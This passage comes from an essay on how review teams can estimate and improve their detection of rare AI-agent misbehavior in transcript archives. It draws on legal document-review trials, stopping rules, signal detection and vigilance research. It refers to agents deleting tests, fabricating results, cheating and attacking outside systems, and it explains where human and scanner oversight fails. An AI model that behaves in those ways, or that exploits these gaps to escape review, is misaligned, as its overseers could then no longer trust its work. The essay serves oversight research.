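The estimate is 18, close to the true 20, but this is partly luck. One find in the last group would have raised the estimate to 198. The method requires evaluators to read a random sample from every group. Evaluators who select transcripts by a rule such as "read all the failures" can estimate a total only if they also sample the rest.

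The team can estimate recall without this extra reading by seeding the archive with transcripts that have known problems, as some companies do in their reviewers' queues, and counting how many the search catches. If it catches 14 of 20, estimated recall is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 88%. If the same search found 12 real problems, the estimated total number of real problems is 12 / 0.7, or about 17.

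This works only if the seeded cases are as hard to find as the real ones. People can seed only problems they have thought of, so the result may not apply to unfamiliar kinds. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* used artificial violations to develop its scanners because natural ones were scarce, but excluded the artificial ones from its final performance figures.

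A third estimate comes from the overlap between two independent reviewers. Ecologists use the same method to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose two people read the same 240 transcripts. One finds 8 problems, the other finds 6, and 4 are on both lists. The first reviewer caught 4 of the second's 6, or two thirds. If that is the reviewer's usual rate, the 8 finds are two thirds of the total:

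Estimated total = (8 × 6) / 4 = 12

Between them they found 10, so about 2 remain. This estimate is sound only if the problems one reviewer finds are no more likely than the rest to be found by the other. In practice, both are likely to catch the obvious ones, which makes the estimate too low. If 10 of 20 problems are obvious and 10 are subtle, and each reviewer catches 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, each will find about 9, with about 6.5 in common. The formula then gives 12.5 instead of 20. If the reviewers disagree about what counts as a problem, their lists overlap less and the estimate rises. And if both read only what one scanner flagged, their overlap can't be used to estimate how many problems the scanner missed.

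*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) uses a related estimator to decide when to end a search. The search stops when the estimated share found reaches a target. The optimistic version of this rule divides the number of finds by the best estimate of the total, and the conservative version divides by the upper end of the confidence interval. The conservative version seems safer for rare, serious cases, but it can't correct for a kind of problem that every reader misses.

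### What lawyers thought they had found

In a lawsuit, each side may have to search huge collections for every document relevant to a request. Because so much money is at stake, there have been document-review trials that measure recall, which few other fields can afford.

The best-known trial is Blair and Maron's *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985). Two lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit made 51 requests for information from almost 40,000 documents. Paralegals who knew the case turned the requests into keyword searches, and the lawyers judged the results and asked for more. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it was satisfactory, which meant it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

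Average recall over the 40 requests measured was 20%. This was a maximum, because Blair and Maron sampled for missed documents only in parts of the collection where they expected to find many. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that they came from outside their search results. The study took six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

Average precision was 79%, so most of what the lawyers saw was relevant, and they could not see what the search had missed. Their keywords missed documents because people described the same thing in different ways. Some of those involved called the accident at the centre of the case an "unfortunate situation". Blair and Maron spent a 40-hour week tracing one device through five different names, and stopped only because they ran out of time.

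The information scientist Gerard Salton objected that the searchers could have found more by broadening their queries and accepting more irrelevant results. A language model can also recognise an accident under another name, so the 20% figure is not a good estimate for modern scanners. The lawyers' overconfidence is more likely to apply to transcript reviewers, because they also see only what their search returns. In a later experiment by Dostert and Kelly, most participants thought they had found 51% to 60% of the relevant documents, but average recall was 7%.

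### How often two reviewers agree

Measuring recall requires someone to decide which documents are relevant, and people often decide differently. Researchers measure agreement by overlap, which is the number of documents both reviewers marked relevant divided by the number that at least one of them marked relevant.

Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, collected earlier results. Overlap among professional information specialists was 42% to 49%. Two teams that reviewed the same 5,000 documents from a corporate merger had an overlap of 28% with each other and about 16% with the original review. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, cite overlaps of only 60% to 81% even when the same expert judged the same documents at different times. Blair and Maron's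 lawyers, however, were almost perfectly consistent on repeat judgements.

When relevant items are rare, percentage agreement can hide how much reviewers disagree. If two reviewers each mark 20 of 10,000 transcripts and have 10 in common, they agree on 99.8% of the archive, but their overlap is 10 of the 30 transcripts that at least one of them marked, or 33%. Teams that report agreement on rare misbehavior should include the overlap.

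### Trials of ranked review

In technology-assisted review, people judge some of the documents, and software uses their decisions to rank or classify the rest. Grossman and Cormack compared this with having people read every document, using data from a trial that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran in 2009. The collection contained 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron. Law students or professional reviewers judged a sample for each request for documents, and Grossman and Cormack estimated how well the reviewers would have done on the whole collection.

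| Subject of request | Reading everything: recall / precision | Technology-assisted: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 76% / 5% | 78% / 91% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 80% / 27% | 67% / 88% |
| Financial forecasts | 25% / 13% | 87% / 69% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | 37% / 26% | 76% / 84% |
| Football and gambling | 79% / 89% | 76% / 91% |

The assisted teams read between 0.5% and 4.1% of the collection. Their recall averaged 77%, compared with 59% for manual review of the whole collection, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gain in precision was large and clear. Grossman and Cormack had chosen the two of eleven teams they thought most likely to beat manual review, and Cormack had worked on one of the two. The trial is therefore better evidence of what good assisted review can achieve than of what a typical team should expect.

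They also examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had wrongly rejected. They judged 65% of these rejections plain mistakes, 31% misreadings of the guidelines and only 4% debatable. One reviewer, looking for documents about shredding, had rejected an email whose writer planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m. Clearer definitions would have prevented at most about a third of these misses.

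Human help doesn't always improve a ranking. *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) re-examines a 2016 trial in which a fully automatic method scored 0.71 on a combined measure of recall and precision, while two methods with human assistance scored 0.67 and 0.51. The paper examines how far other differences between the methods might explain the gap.

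### When the reader is the weak point

In 2026, the law firm Redgrave published a trial that separates mistakes in ranking from mistakes in reading. The firm ran two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. In one, a 24-person team spent 1,123 hours judging documents in an order set by a machine-learning tool. In the other, a generative AI tool labelled every document, and a lawyer spent 18 hours on the review. An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 relevant. The AI tool's recall on those 73 was 88%, and the team's was 64%.

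The team's own quality check had reported 100%. The legal technology analyst Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* that the check sampled the documents the process had set aside, so it could not detect relevant ones that a reviewer had read and wrongly rejected. The tool also used those rejections as training examples.

Cormack and Grossman objected that the headline comparison was unequal, because human reviewers had filtered the generative AI tool's selections but not the machine-learning tool's. The machine-learning tool had 97% recall without this filter, while the generative AI tool's recall fell to 59.5% with it. Most of the loss came from the reviewers, who rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant. Cormack and Grossman favour their own ranking method, but this calculation does not depend on it. The loss was smaller in an earlier trial. Grossman and Cormack (2021)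 recalculated its results in *Reaffirming the Superiority of Human Attorneys in Legal Document Review* and found that human screening after ranking raised precision from 81% to 89% and lowered recall from 75% to 72%.

The expert in the Redgrave trial could also be wrong. After reading the AI tool's reasoning, the expert relabeled ten documents from irrelevant to relevant. Cameron points out that nobody can tell whether the new labels were correct or the reasoning was merely persuasive.

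For transcripts, overall recall is the share of problems the scanner flags multiplied by the share of those the reader recognises. If the scanner flags 12 of the 20 and the reader recognises 66% of those, the reader finds about 8, for a recall of 40%. A sample of unflagged transcripts would not include problems that the scanner flagged but the reader missed, so the team should also have someone re-read transcripts that a reader cleared.

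### What changes with transcripts

Serious misbehavior may be rarer in agent transcripts than relevant documents are in a lawsuit. In the Redgrave trial, 7.3% of documents were relevant. Cormack and Grossman put the 2009 trial's collection at 569,034 emails and the relevant share at between 0.3% and 1.5%. Even 0.3% is about 1,700 emails. The invented archive has only 20 bad transcripts, so software that learns from reviewers' decisions would have few examples of misbehavior to learn from.

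Long transcripts add to the work because each one takes longer to judge. In 2009, Cormack's team made most of its judgements in about three seconds each and spent an average of 30 hours on each request. One method that Cormack and Grossman tested in 2026 learned from 2,000 judged documents. At 10 minutes each, judging 2,000 transcripts would take 333 hours. A scanner that is given a written question can start without judged examples, but the team still needs some to measure how well it works.

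Scanners often perform poorly on long transcripts, so Dubois and colleagues advise splitting them into smaller units and making the scanner cite the passage behind each flag. Splitting also creates more chances for false alarms. If a scanner wrongly flags 1% of passages and each transcript has 25, it will flag about 22% of clean transcripts. In the archive, that means more than 2,200 false alarms for 20 real cases.

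Vague criteria can create as much work. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) tested language models on choosing research papers for a review whose criteria were hard to apply. The set-up with the best recall, 84%, kept 57% of all the records. If a scanner kept the same share of the archive, reviewers would have to read about 5,700 transcripts, which would take 950 hours. The question "Did the agent defeat the purpose of the task?" could easily be as hard to apply. "Did the agent edit a test file?" is easier to answer, but it covers only one way of cheating.

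### When it is safe to stop

Many legal teams stop reviewing when new batches contain few relevant documents. This resembles Charnov's rule for when a foraging animal should leave a patch of food, and it gives no guarantee about how many relevant documents remain. To get a guarantee, a team can draw a random sample from the unread documents and stop if none in the sample are relevant. Otherwise, the team continues reviewing and tests again later.

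Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, show that repeating such a test is misleading because each repeat gives the team another chance to stop because of luck. If 1% of unread transcripts are bad, a sample of 60 has a 55% chance of containing no bad ones. If the team tests up to three times and little changes in between, it has about a 91% chance of getting a clean sample and stopping.

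They also reject the "countdown" method, in which a team estimates the total from a random sample and stops when it has found that many. In the invented archive, finding one bad transcript in a random sample of 240 would give an estimate of 42 among all 10,000. The team would then read the whole archive without finding 42.

Their alternative is to collect a random set of relevant documents first, and end the main search only when it has found a fixed number of them. For 95% confidence of at least 80% recall, the smallest workable set is 14 documents, and the search must find all of them. If recall were below 80%, the chance of finding all 14 would be under 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%. Larger sets allow a few misses and often reduce the total amount of review, because the search is less likely to continue far past its recall target.

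This is practical for common problems. At a prevalence of 10%, a reviewer would find 14 examples in about 140 random transcripts. In the invented archive, finding 14 would take about 6,700 transcripts, or two thirds of the total.

Other researchers question whether recall is the right target at all. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) argues that a recall target can force people to keep reading when more evidence would not change their answer. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, propose that reviewers continue only while:

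(chance that the next document contains decisive evidence) × (value of knowing the truth) > cost of reading it

Suppose a team is about to approve an agent but thinks there is a 10% chance that the archive contains serious misbehavior. If wrongly approving the agent would be worse than catching the problem by the equivalent of 500 hours' work, knowing the truth is worth 0.1 × 500, or 50 hours. A transcript takes 10 minutes to read, so it is worth reading if it would have more than a 1 in 300 chance of revealing the misbehavior, assuming there is any. If misbehavior would show up in 5% of the top-ranked transcripts (1 in 20) and 0.2% of randomly chosen ones (1 in 500), only the top-ranked ones are worth reading.

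In tests on patent searches and medical reviews, Fletcher and Stevenson's rules generally gave better results than recall targets, under the costs and payoffs they chose. For agent transcripts, which ones are worth reading depends heavily on figures a team may have to guess. If wrongly approving the agent would lose the team 50,000 hours instead of 500, and wrongly rejecting it would also lose 50,000, even the random transcripts become worth reading.

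The rule also depends on what the team has to decide. A single serious case may be enough to withhold approval from an agent, just as one earlier invention can defeat a patent application. But a team that needs to warn everyone an agent has harmed has to keep searching after it finds the first victim.

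## Laboratory research on attention and rare targets

In the Redgrave trial, reviewers read and rejected about a third of the relevant documents. Psychologists have studied misses like these since the 1940s, mostly with people watching displays or searching images. They have found several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A tired reviewer may need a rest, while a reviewer who no longer expects to find anything may need to see more bad transcripts.

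### Sensitivity and criterion

In signal detection theory, a reviewer can miss a problem because of low sensitivity or a strict criterion. The theory assumes that every transcript arouses some level of suspicion. Bad transcripts arouse more on average than harmless ones, but the two ranges overlap, so the reviewer needs a cut-off above which to report a problem. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, and the criterion is the position of the cut-off. A reviewer with a strict criterion reports only strong suspicions, and so raises fewer false alarms but misses more problems.

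Both measures come from the hit rate H (the share of bad transcripts that the reviewer reports) and the false alarm rate F (the share of harmless ones that the reviewer reports):

Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A reviewer who reports 84% of bad transcripts and 16% of harmless ones has a sensitivity of 2 and a neutral criterion of 0. A second reviewer who reports 58% and 3.6% has the same sensitivity but a criterion of 0.8. The second reviewer misses more than twice as many bad transcripts but is equally good at telling them from harmless ones.

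Reviewers may catch fewer problems because fatigue has weakened their judgement or because they have come to expect nothing, and a team that records only hits can't tell which. When fatigue weakens judgement, hits fall while false alarms rise or stay level, so sensitivity drops. When reviewers expect nothing, only their criterion changes. They need more evidence before they flag a transcript, so hits and false alarms both fall.

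A strict criterion is sometimes correct. Reporting is worthwhile when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a bad transcript as from a harmless one:

β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here p is the prevalence, and a neutral criterion corresponds to a β of 1. In the invented archive p is 0.2%, so (1 − p)/p is 499, and a neutral criterion is right only if a miss is 499 times as bad as a false alarm. The table shows what a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 would report after reading all 10,000 transcripts with the best criterion for each ratio of how bad a miss is to how bad a false alarm is.

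| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | β | Problems found, out of 20 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 5 | 12 | 356 |
| 499 | 1 | 17 | 1,583 |

If both errors are equally bad, the reviewer should report almost nothing. But if each false alarm takes a colleague ten minutes to check, 499 of them take about 83 hours, and many teams would accept that to avoid missing an attack on a real company. Sorting the archive first makes the choice easier. In the scanner's top 240 transcripts, 5% are bad, and (1 − p)/p falls to 19.

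### Long sessions

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth wanted to know why wartime radar operators missed signals, so he had people watch a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and report the occasional double-length step. They got worse at it as the session went on, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In studies of this kind it often appears after 15 to 20 minutes, according to the review in Buser (2023), *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. Hits fall, false alarms rise and responses slow down, which suggests a loss of sensitivity.

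Psychologists disagree about why attention declines during long tasks. Resource theory holds that sustained attention uses up a limited supply of mental resources, so harder work should wear people out sooner. Underload theory holds that monotony lets attention drift, so a busier task should help. Buser finds more support for resource theory. People also tend to report more distress and a heavier workload after these tasks, which is easier to explain if the work is draining than if it is dull.

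Neither theory fits airport baggage screening very well. European rules limit continuous screening of X-ray images to 20 minutes, probably because of the vigilance research. To test the limit, Buser and colleagues had 71 professional screeners inspect images in two one-hour sessions. One group took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and the other worked straight through. Detection did not decline over the hour in either group, and breaks did not affect it, but the screeners without breaks reported more distress.

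In a four-month field study that followed, 22 airport screeners could work for up to an hour at a time. They inspected about 250,000 images, including more than 6,000 in which software had inserted an artificial threat. Their hit rate fell during a session only when they inspected many images per minute. This counts against underload theory, because the decline occurred when screeners were busier. But screeners could stop when they felt tired, and sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the longest sessions probably came from people who still felt alert.

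As these sessions went on, screeners also decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search. An earlier four-hour laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues also found that hits and false alarms both fell, but sensitivity did not. Buser favours Rubinstein's explanation that searchers save effort by changing how they respond. If this is right, a long session can make people more willing to decide that nothing is wrong even before it affects their ability to recognise a threat.

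### Expecting to find nothing

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even in short sessions. This is called the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched simulated baggage images, and their miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that rarity alone has raised miss rates from about 10% to 30% or 40% across many tasks.

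Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between conditions in which 1% to 30% of trials contained a target and conditions in which 40% to 60% did. When targets were rare, participants' criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large shift. Rarity had no significant effect on sensitivity, the ability to distinguish trials with a target from trials without one. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in the criterion, so the average may be too high. Professional searchers were not reliably less affected than novices.

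The effect also seems to occur in hospitals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, studied expert readers of breast X-rays. They added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to an urban hospital's normal screening work over nine months, and six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session (*Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*). In normal work, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. In the later session, all six readers found seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight (AuntMinnie, *Is the human brain wired to miss breast cancer*). The seven are stronger evidence of the effect, because a group of six is more likely than a single reader to include someone who catches a difficult case. Besides having a higher prevalence of cancer, the later session differed from clinical work because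 the readers were taking part in a study.

Few laboratory studies test targets that appear in less than 1% of trials. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, a paper by Mitroff and Biggs, used millions of trials from a phone game called Airport Scanner, in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's report *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of trials, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%. Players had little practice with the rarest items, which may account for part of the gap.

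Players of the game were more likely to miss rare kinds of illegal items, even though they often found other kinds. Similarly, a transcript reviewer who finds a deleted test every hour may stay alert to deleted tests but be no more likely to notice an agent that has attacked an outside system.

Telling people how common targets are does not seem to have the same effect as experience. In Buser's study, 71 screeners knew the share of images with threats in each session, 12.5% in one and 50% in the other. But their criterion for reporting a threat still took about 20 minutes to settle, becoming stricter when threats were rare and looser when they were common. So a team leader who warns reviewers that serious misbehavior exists may not prevent them from adopting a stricter criterion when it is rare.

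Feedback after every answer makes the shift larger, according to Caruso and colleagues, probably because the searcher keeps learning that "nothing there" was correct. Transcript reviewers rarely get such feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate the shift among them. Without feedback, people can drift the other way. In experiments by Levari and colleagues, people sorted items one at a time and began to include borderline cases in a category as clear examples became rarer. Caruso and colleagues note that search tasks have not reliably produced this reversal. But deciding whether an agent "cheated" is partly a sorting task, and reviewers who see few serious cases could start to apply the word to minor ones, which would keep the count of cheating level even as the cases counted became less serious.

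### Tired, bored or no longer expecting anything

Rare targets can also make people stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task or something else.

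People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, also accounting for prevalence, or how often targets appeared, did little to improve on mind wandering as an explanation. Dewis and colleagues still concluded that prevalence probably has some direct effect, because much earlier research points to one.

The self-reports of mind wandering may be biased. Low prevalence clearly went with more mind wandering on searches that contained a target, but not on searches without one, even though people could not know in advance which kind was coming. People who had just spotted a T may have been more inclined to say they were concentrating. If so, some of the reported mind wandering would be a result of missing the target rather than the cause.

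If the finding holds up, a strict criterion does not fully explain the prevalence effect, and a reviewer whose mind wanders in a dull queue needs something other than a lower threshold. Reading time won't reliably identify such a reviewer, because a long time on a transcript can mean either careful reading or mind wandering. In the experiment, low prevalence made people faster to answer that no target was there, but mind wandering made them slower.

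### After the first find

Radiologists noticed that someone who finds one abnormality in an image may miss a second. They called this satisfaction of search because they thought the first find satisfied the searcher, who then stopped looking. Another explanation is that the first find takes up attention or memory needed for the rest of the search. Researchers test for the effect by comparing how often people find a target when it is alone with how often they find it after finding another target. If reviewers caught 80% of fabricated results in otherwise clean runs, but only 60% in runs where they had already found a deleted test, the effect would be 20 percentage points.

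Finding one target does not reduce accuracy on the next in every search task. *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* reports two experiments in which it did not. In the first, people missed more targets when these were members of a broad category than when they were specific items. A reviewer looking for "anything the agent should not have done" is searching for a very broad category.

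Transcript reviewers also have practical reasons to stop early. Once a reviewer has recorded one problem, the run counts as bad, and a team that measures finds per hour rewards moving on to the next run. But a second problem in the same run may be more serious, as in the misconfigured AISI task. Teams that want to find the most serious event in each run, rather than count bad runs, should have reviewers read the whole transcript even after they find a problem.

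### When a scanner has already judged the transcript

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement even when it is wrong. A reviewer may confirm a scanner's mistaken flag, or miss a problem because the scanner did not flag it. The second error is harder to correct because the transcript may not get another review.

Some reliance on the scanner is reasonable. In the invented archive, (1 − p)/p is 19 among the scanner's top 240 transcripts but about 1,200 among the rest, so a reviewer should require stronger evidence before reporting a transcript outside the top 240. Reliance becomes bias when the reviewer gives the scanner's result more weight than its accuracy justifies, or counts it twice by reading an unflagged transcript less carefully and then treating the lack of findings as new evidence.

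A related problem is anchoring. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research that found people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Anchoring could explain why the expert in the Redgrave trial relabelled some documents after reading the AI tool's reasoning.

A scanner's good record can make reviewers less careful. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that people who monitor a reliable automated system check it less as its failures become rarer. The prevalence effect applies to the scanner's mistakes as well as the agent's, because a reviewer who has confirmed hundreds of correct "no problem" labels expects the next one to be correct too.

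### Which remedies worked

Most attempts to reduce the prevalence effect have failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven in 2007, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, and these also raised false alarms. In a later study, newly trained airport screeners worked through five sets of bags, and threats were common only in the fourth. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners detected threats better in that set and continued to do so in the fifth, when threats were rare again.

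Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, compared presenting seeded cases in one burst with spreading them through the session. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. Each student also did a version with 50 extra displays that gave feedback. Half the students saw the extra displays in one burst, and half of those displays contained a T. The other students saw the extra displays scattered among the real ones, and every extra display contained a T. Both arrangements raised detection in the real displays, with no significant rise in false alarms.

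In further experiments, people looked for both a T and an O, and their detection of each letter improved in proportion to how many of the seeds contained it. Eye tracking showed that seeds drew people's gaze towards items that resembled the seeded target, but did not make them inspect more of the display. The benefit seemed to come from making the target feel more common, and feedback alone did not explain it. Seeding transcripts with deleted tests would probably help reviewers notice other deleted tests, but do little to help them notice an unfamiliar kind of attack.

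The proportion of seeds was also high. With the 50 scattered seeds, a quarter of the displays contained a target. A reviewer with 240 transcripts would need 48 seeds to match that ratio of seeds to real cases, which would take eight hours. Airports insert artificial threats into only about 1% to 4% of images, a rate that would give the same reviewer between 2 and 10 seeds.

Seeds can also measure each reviewer's performance, but this takes many seeds. In four years of airport data, Buser found that a screener's hit rate on artificial threats became moderately reliable after about 100 threats. Screeners with higher hit rates also did better in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real threats through. However, scores rose over the years, which made it harder to tell screeners apart, so Buser recommends regularly replacing some of the images. At ten minutes per transcript, 100 seeds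 would take each reviewer nearly 17 hours. A small team can pool its results to estimate overall recall, but can't say much about individual reviewers.

Becker and colleagues list several other remedies that failed, including using an eye tracker to show people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at and showing them half the items at a time. But the prevalence effect disappeared when people had to pick the item most like the target instead of saying whether a target was present. However, they then picked something on every display, and the effect returned when researchers added a second step asking whether the chosen item really was a target. A reviewer could mark the most suspicious passage in every transcript without ruling on it, but someone would still have to judge 240 passages, nearly all of them harmless, and would face the same problem at that stage.

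Having two people search reduced the prevalence effect in some experiments but not in others. In a breast-screening task, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that seeded cases did no better than a second screener. A second look might help because many misses seem to be chance lapses. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) cites a letter-search experiment in which people who missed a target were hardly more likely than usual to miss it when the same display came up again.

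Whether a second reading is worth the time depends on how common problems are among the transcripts being reread. Suppose a reviewer recognises 8 of the 12 problems in the scanner's top 240 transcripts. The other 4 are among the 232 transcripts that the reviewer cleared or wrongly reported, a rate of 1.7%, compared with 0.08% among the unflagged transcripts. If the second reader's lapses are independent of the first's, the second reader would find about 20 times as many problems per hour by rereading those 232 as by reading random unflagged transcripts. The advantage would be smaller if both readers missed the same cases, which may happen when both have stopped expecting to find anything.

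### From images to transcripts

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that signals in classic vigilance tasks appear briefly and then vanish, while medical and security screeners can study an image for as long as they like. Transcript reviewers are more like the screeners because they can scroll back. They can still find evidence they missed during a short lapse, provided that something prompts them to look again. The 15-to-20-minute figure is therefore a poor guide to how long a reviewer should read.

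The prevalence effect seems more likely to carry over, because it has appeared with letters, baggage and medical images, and among professionals. Part of it may be specific to fast tasks. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who repeatedly press the "absent" key sometimes start pressing it too soon, and a reviewer who spends ten minutes on a transcript has more time to reconsider. On the other hand, laboratory searchers see many more targets. The low-prevalence group in the mind-wandering experiment saw 142, while a reviewer who reads 240 random transcripts from the archive has a 62% chance of seeing none. These experiments don't show whether reading six transcripts an hour shifts a reviewer's expectations as much as viewing hundreds of images does.

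Targets are also rare within a bad transcript. In the invented leap-year run, the evidence was in one message out of about 145, or 0.7%. A single bad message in a run of 800 would make up 0.13% of it, close to the target frequency at which players of the airport game found only 27% of items. So even a reviewer who reads only flagged transcripts, half of them bad, will scroll through hundreds of harmless messages for each one that matters. Scanners that cite the suspicious passage increase the share of relevant material in what the reviewer reads.

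The greatest difference between these laboratory tasks and transcript review is that a laboratory target, such as a letter T, is easy to recognise once seen. A transcript reviewer may read the decisive message with full attention and still not realise that the instructions ruled the action out, or that a command did something unusual. Rest and seeded cases cannot make up for missing knowledge of the task. Yet text reviewers also miss obvious cases, as Grossman and Cormack found with legal documents. Their trial did not vary how common the targets were, so it cannot show whether rarity caused those mistakes.

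### The argument that oversight wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper that checking AI agents gradually makes people worse at it ("oversight degrades the overseer"). The paper draws on earlier research about automation and reports no experiment of its own. It starts from a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise the work and follow what is happening, so they are least prepared when they have to step in.

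According to one argument, people who use agents face a stream of approval requests and more output than they can read, and begin to approve without looking closely. As they hand over more of the work, they lose the skill to judge it. If developers treat those approvals as evidence of good work and train on them, the next agent may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that users scrutinize even less.

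Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that users evaluate a search engine's results, but have to authorise an agent's actions while keeping track of a plan in progress. They partly accept that better tools will help, but point out that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust. They also reject the view that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary, partly because training on inattentive people's ratings could reward the wrong behaviour.

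This argument is mostly about people who approve actions as they happen and want the agent to finish their task. It applies less strongly to someone who reads finished transcripts, who has no stake in the result and does not have to keep up with the agent. It applies better to reviewers who work mainly from a scanner's summaries and seldom read a whole run. Some of the evidence is also only loosely related to either job, such as a study of brain activity in people who used language models to write essays.

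The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose have uneven support. They recommend enforced breaks, which reduced distress but did not improve detection in Buser's laboratory study. They suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, but mind-wandering can also slow people down. They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output and using misses to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A reviewer who catches 80% of such errors has a 67% chance of missing at least one of five, so a single miss is weak evidence of the reviewer's mental state.

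Other proposals would add little work for a review team. Reviewers could write down their own judgement before seeing the scanner's, which should reduce anchoring and would leave a record of how often the two judgements differ. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular practice without AI assistance, so that people keep the skills they need to evaluate its output. Reviewers could practise on the random sample of unflagged transcripts that the team needs anyway, reading each one in full without the scanner's notes.

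## Observed searches through large records

Reviewers searching an archive decide for themselves what to look at, unlike participants in a laboratory search task. However carefully they read, they cannot find a problem in a record they never open. Two studies recorded these choices step by step, one with intelligence analysts working out why a rocket had failed and one with students reviewing a recorded computer game. Both predate language-model agents, so they are evidence about how people search large records in general, not agent transcripts in particular.

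### Explaining a rocket failure from 2,000 documents

The European rocket Ariane 5 destroyed itself less than a minute into its first flight, Ariane 501, in June 1996. Its guidance software came from the slower Ariane 4, and the new rocket's horizontal speed produced a number too big for the software to store. The main and backup guidance units both shut down. The flight computer then treated their diagnostic output as flight data, which made the rocket swerve and break up.

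Patterson, Roth and Woods (1999), in *Aiding the Intelligence Analyst in Situations of Data Overload*, asked ten professional intelligence analysts to explain this failure and its consequences using a database of about 2,000 documents, mostly news and trade articles. The analysts had 7 to 30 years' experience, and their managers had picked them as some of the best in their divisions. Several had related expertise, but none could fully answer the question beforehand. In sessions of three to four hours, they used software that let them search by keyword, browse titles and dates, and copy passages into notes. They thought aloud as they worked and then gave a spoken briefing.

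About 60% of the documents dealt directly with the failure, and only about 5% were irrelevant, such as articles about women named Ariane. But many of the relevant ones were unreliable. Early reports included guesses about the cause, translations garbled technical details, and forecasts of the consequences kept changing. Patterson and colleagues judged nine documents to be of high value: the official inquiry's report and eight detailed accounts that credible publications printed after it.

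The study analysed eight of the ten searches. Of the two analysts left out, one researched the wrong satellite failure. The other normally compared documents side by side on paper, and did not finish because the printer was not working.

Six of the eight analysts started with a broader query and added requirements, usually another keyword, until the list looked short enough to browse. The other two started with a query that was already narrow enough. Nobody widened a search. The final lists contained 22 to 419 documents. The analysts opened 4 to 29 of these and relied mainly on 1 to 4. All eight missed high-value documents without knowing it.

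### How one analyst reached the wrong cause

Participant 9, who had 18 years' experience, first searched for documents containing "1996", "European Space Agency" and "satellite". The search returned 250 results. Adding "lost" cut the list to 42, and adding "rocket" cut it to 29. All of these terms came from the written question, but none of the nine high-value documents contained them all, so none appeared in the final list.

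The analyst sorted the list by date and glanced through an article from November 1997 about the second Ariane 5 launch. It mentioned that a software failure had brought down the first rocket, but the analyst did not comment on this. The next article was from the day after the failure, before anyone knew the cause, and described engine nozzles that had swivelled and broken off. The analyst read it closely, decided it was enough to answer the question, and gave a briefing that blamed a mechanical fault in the steering.

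The analyst rated their confidence in the briefing 3 out of 5. When the researchers asked how to raise that rating, the analyst read further, found an article that blamed the software, and corrected the account. When the analyst opened the November 1997 article for the third time, they at first mistook it for new confirmation.

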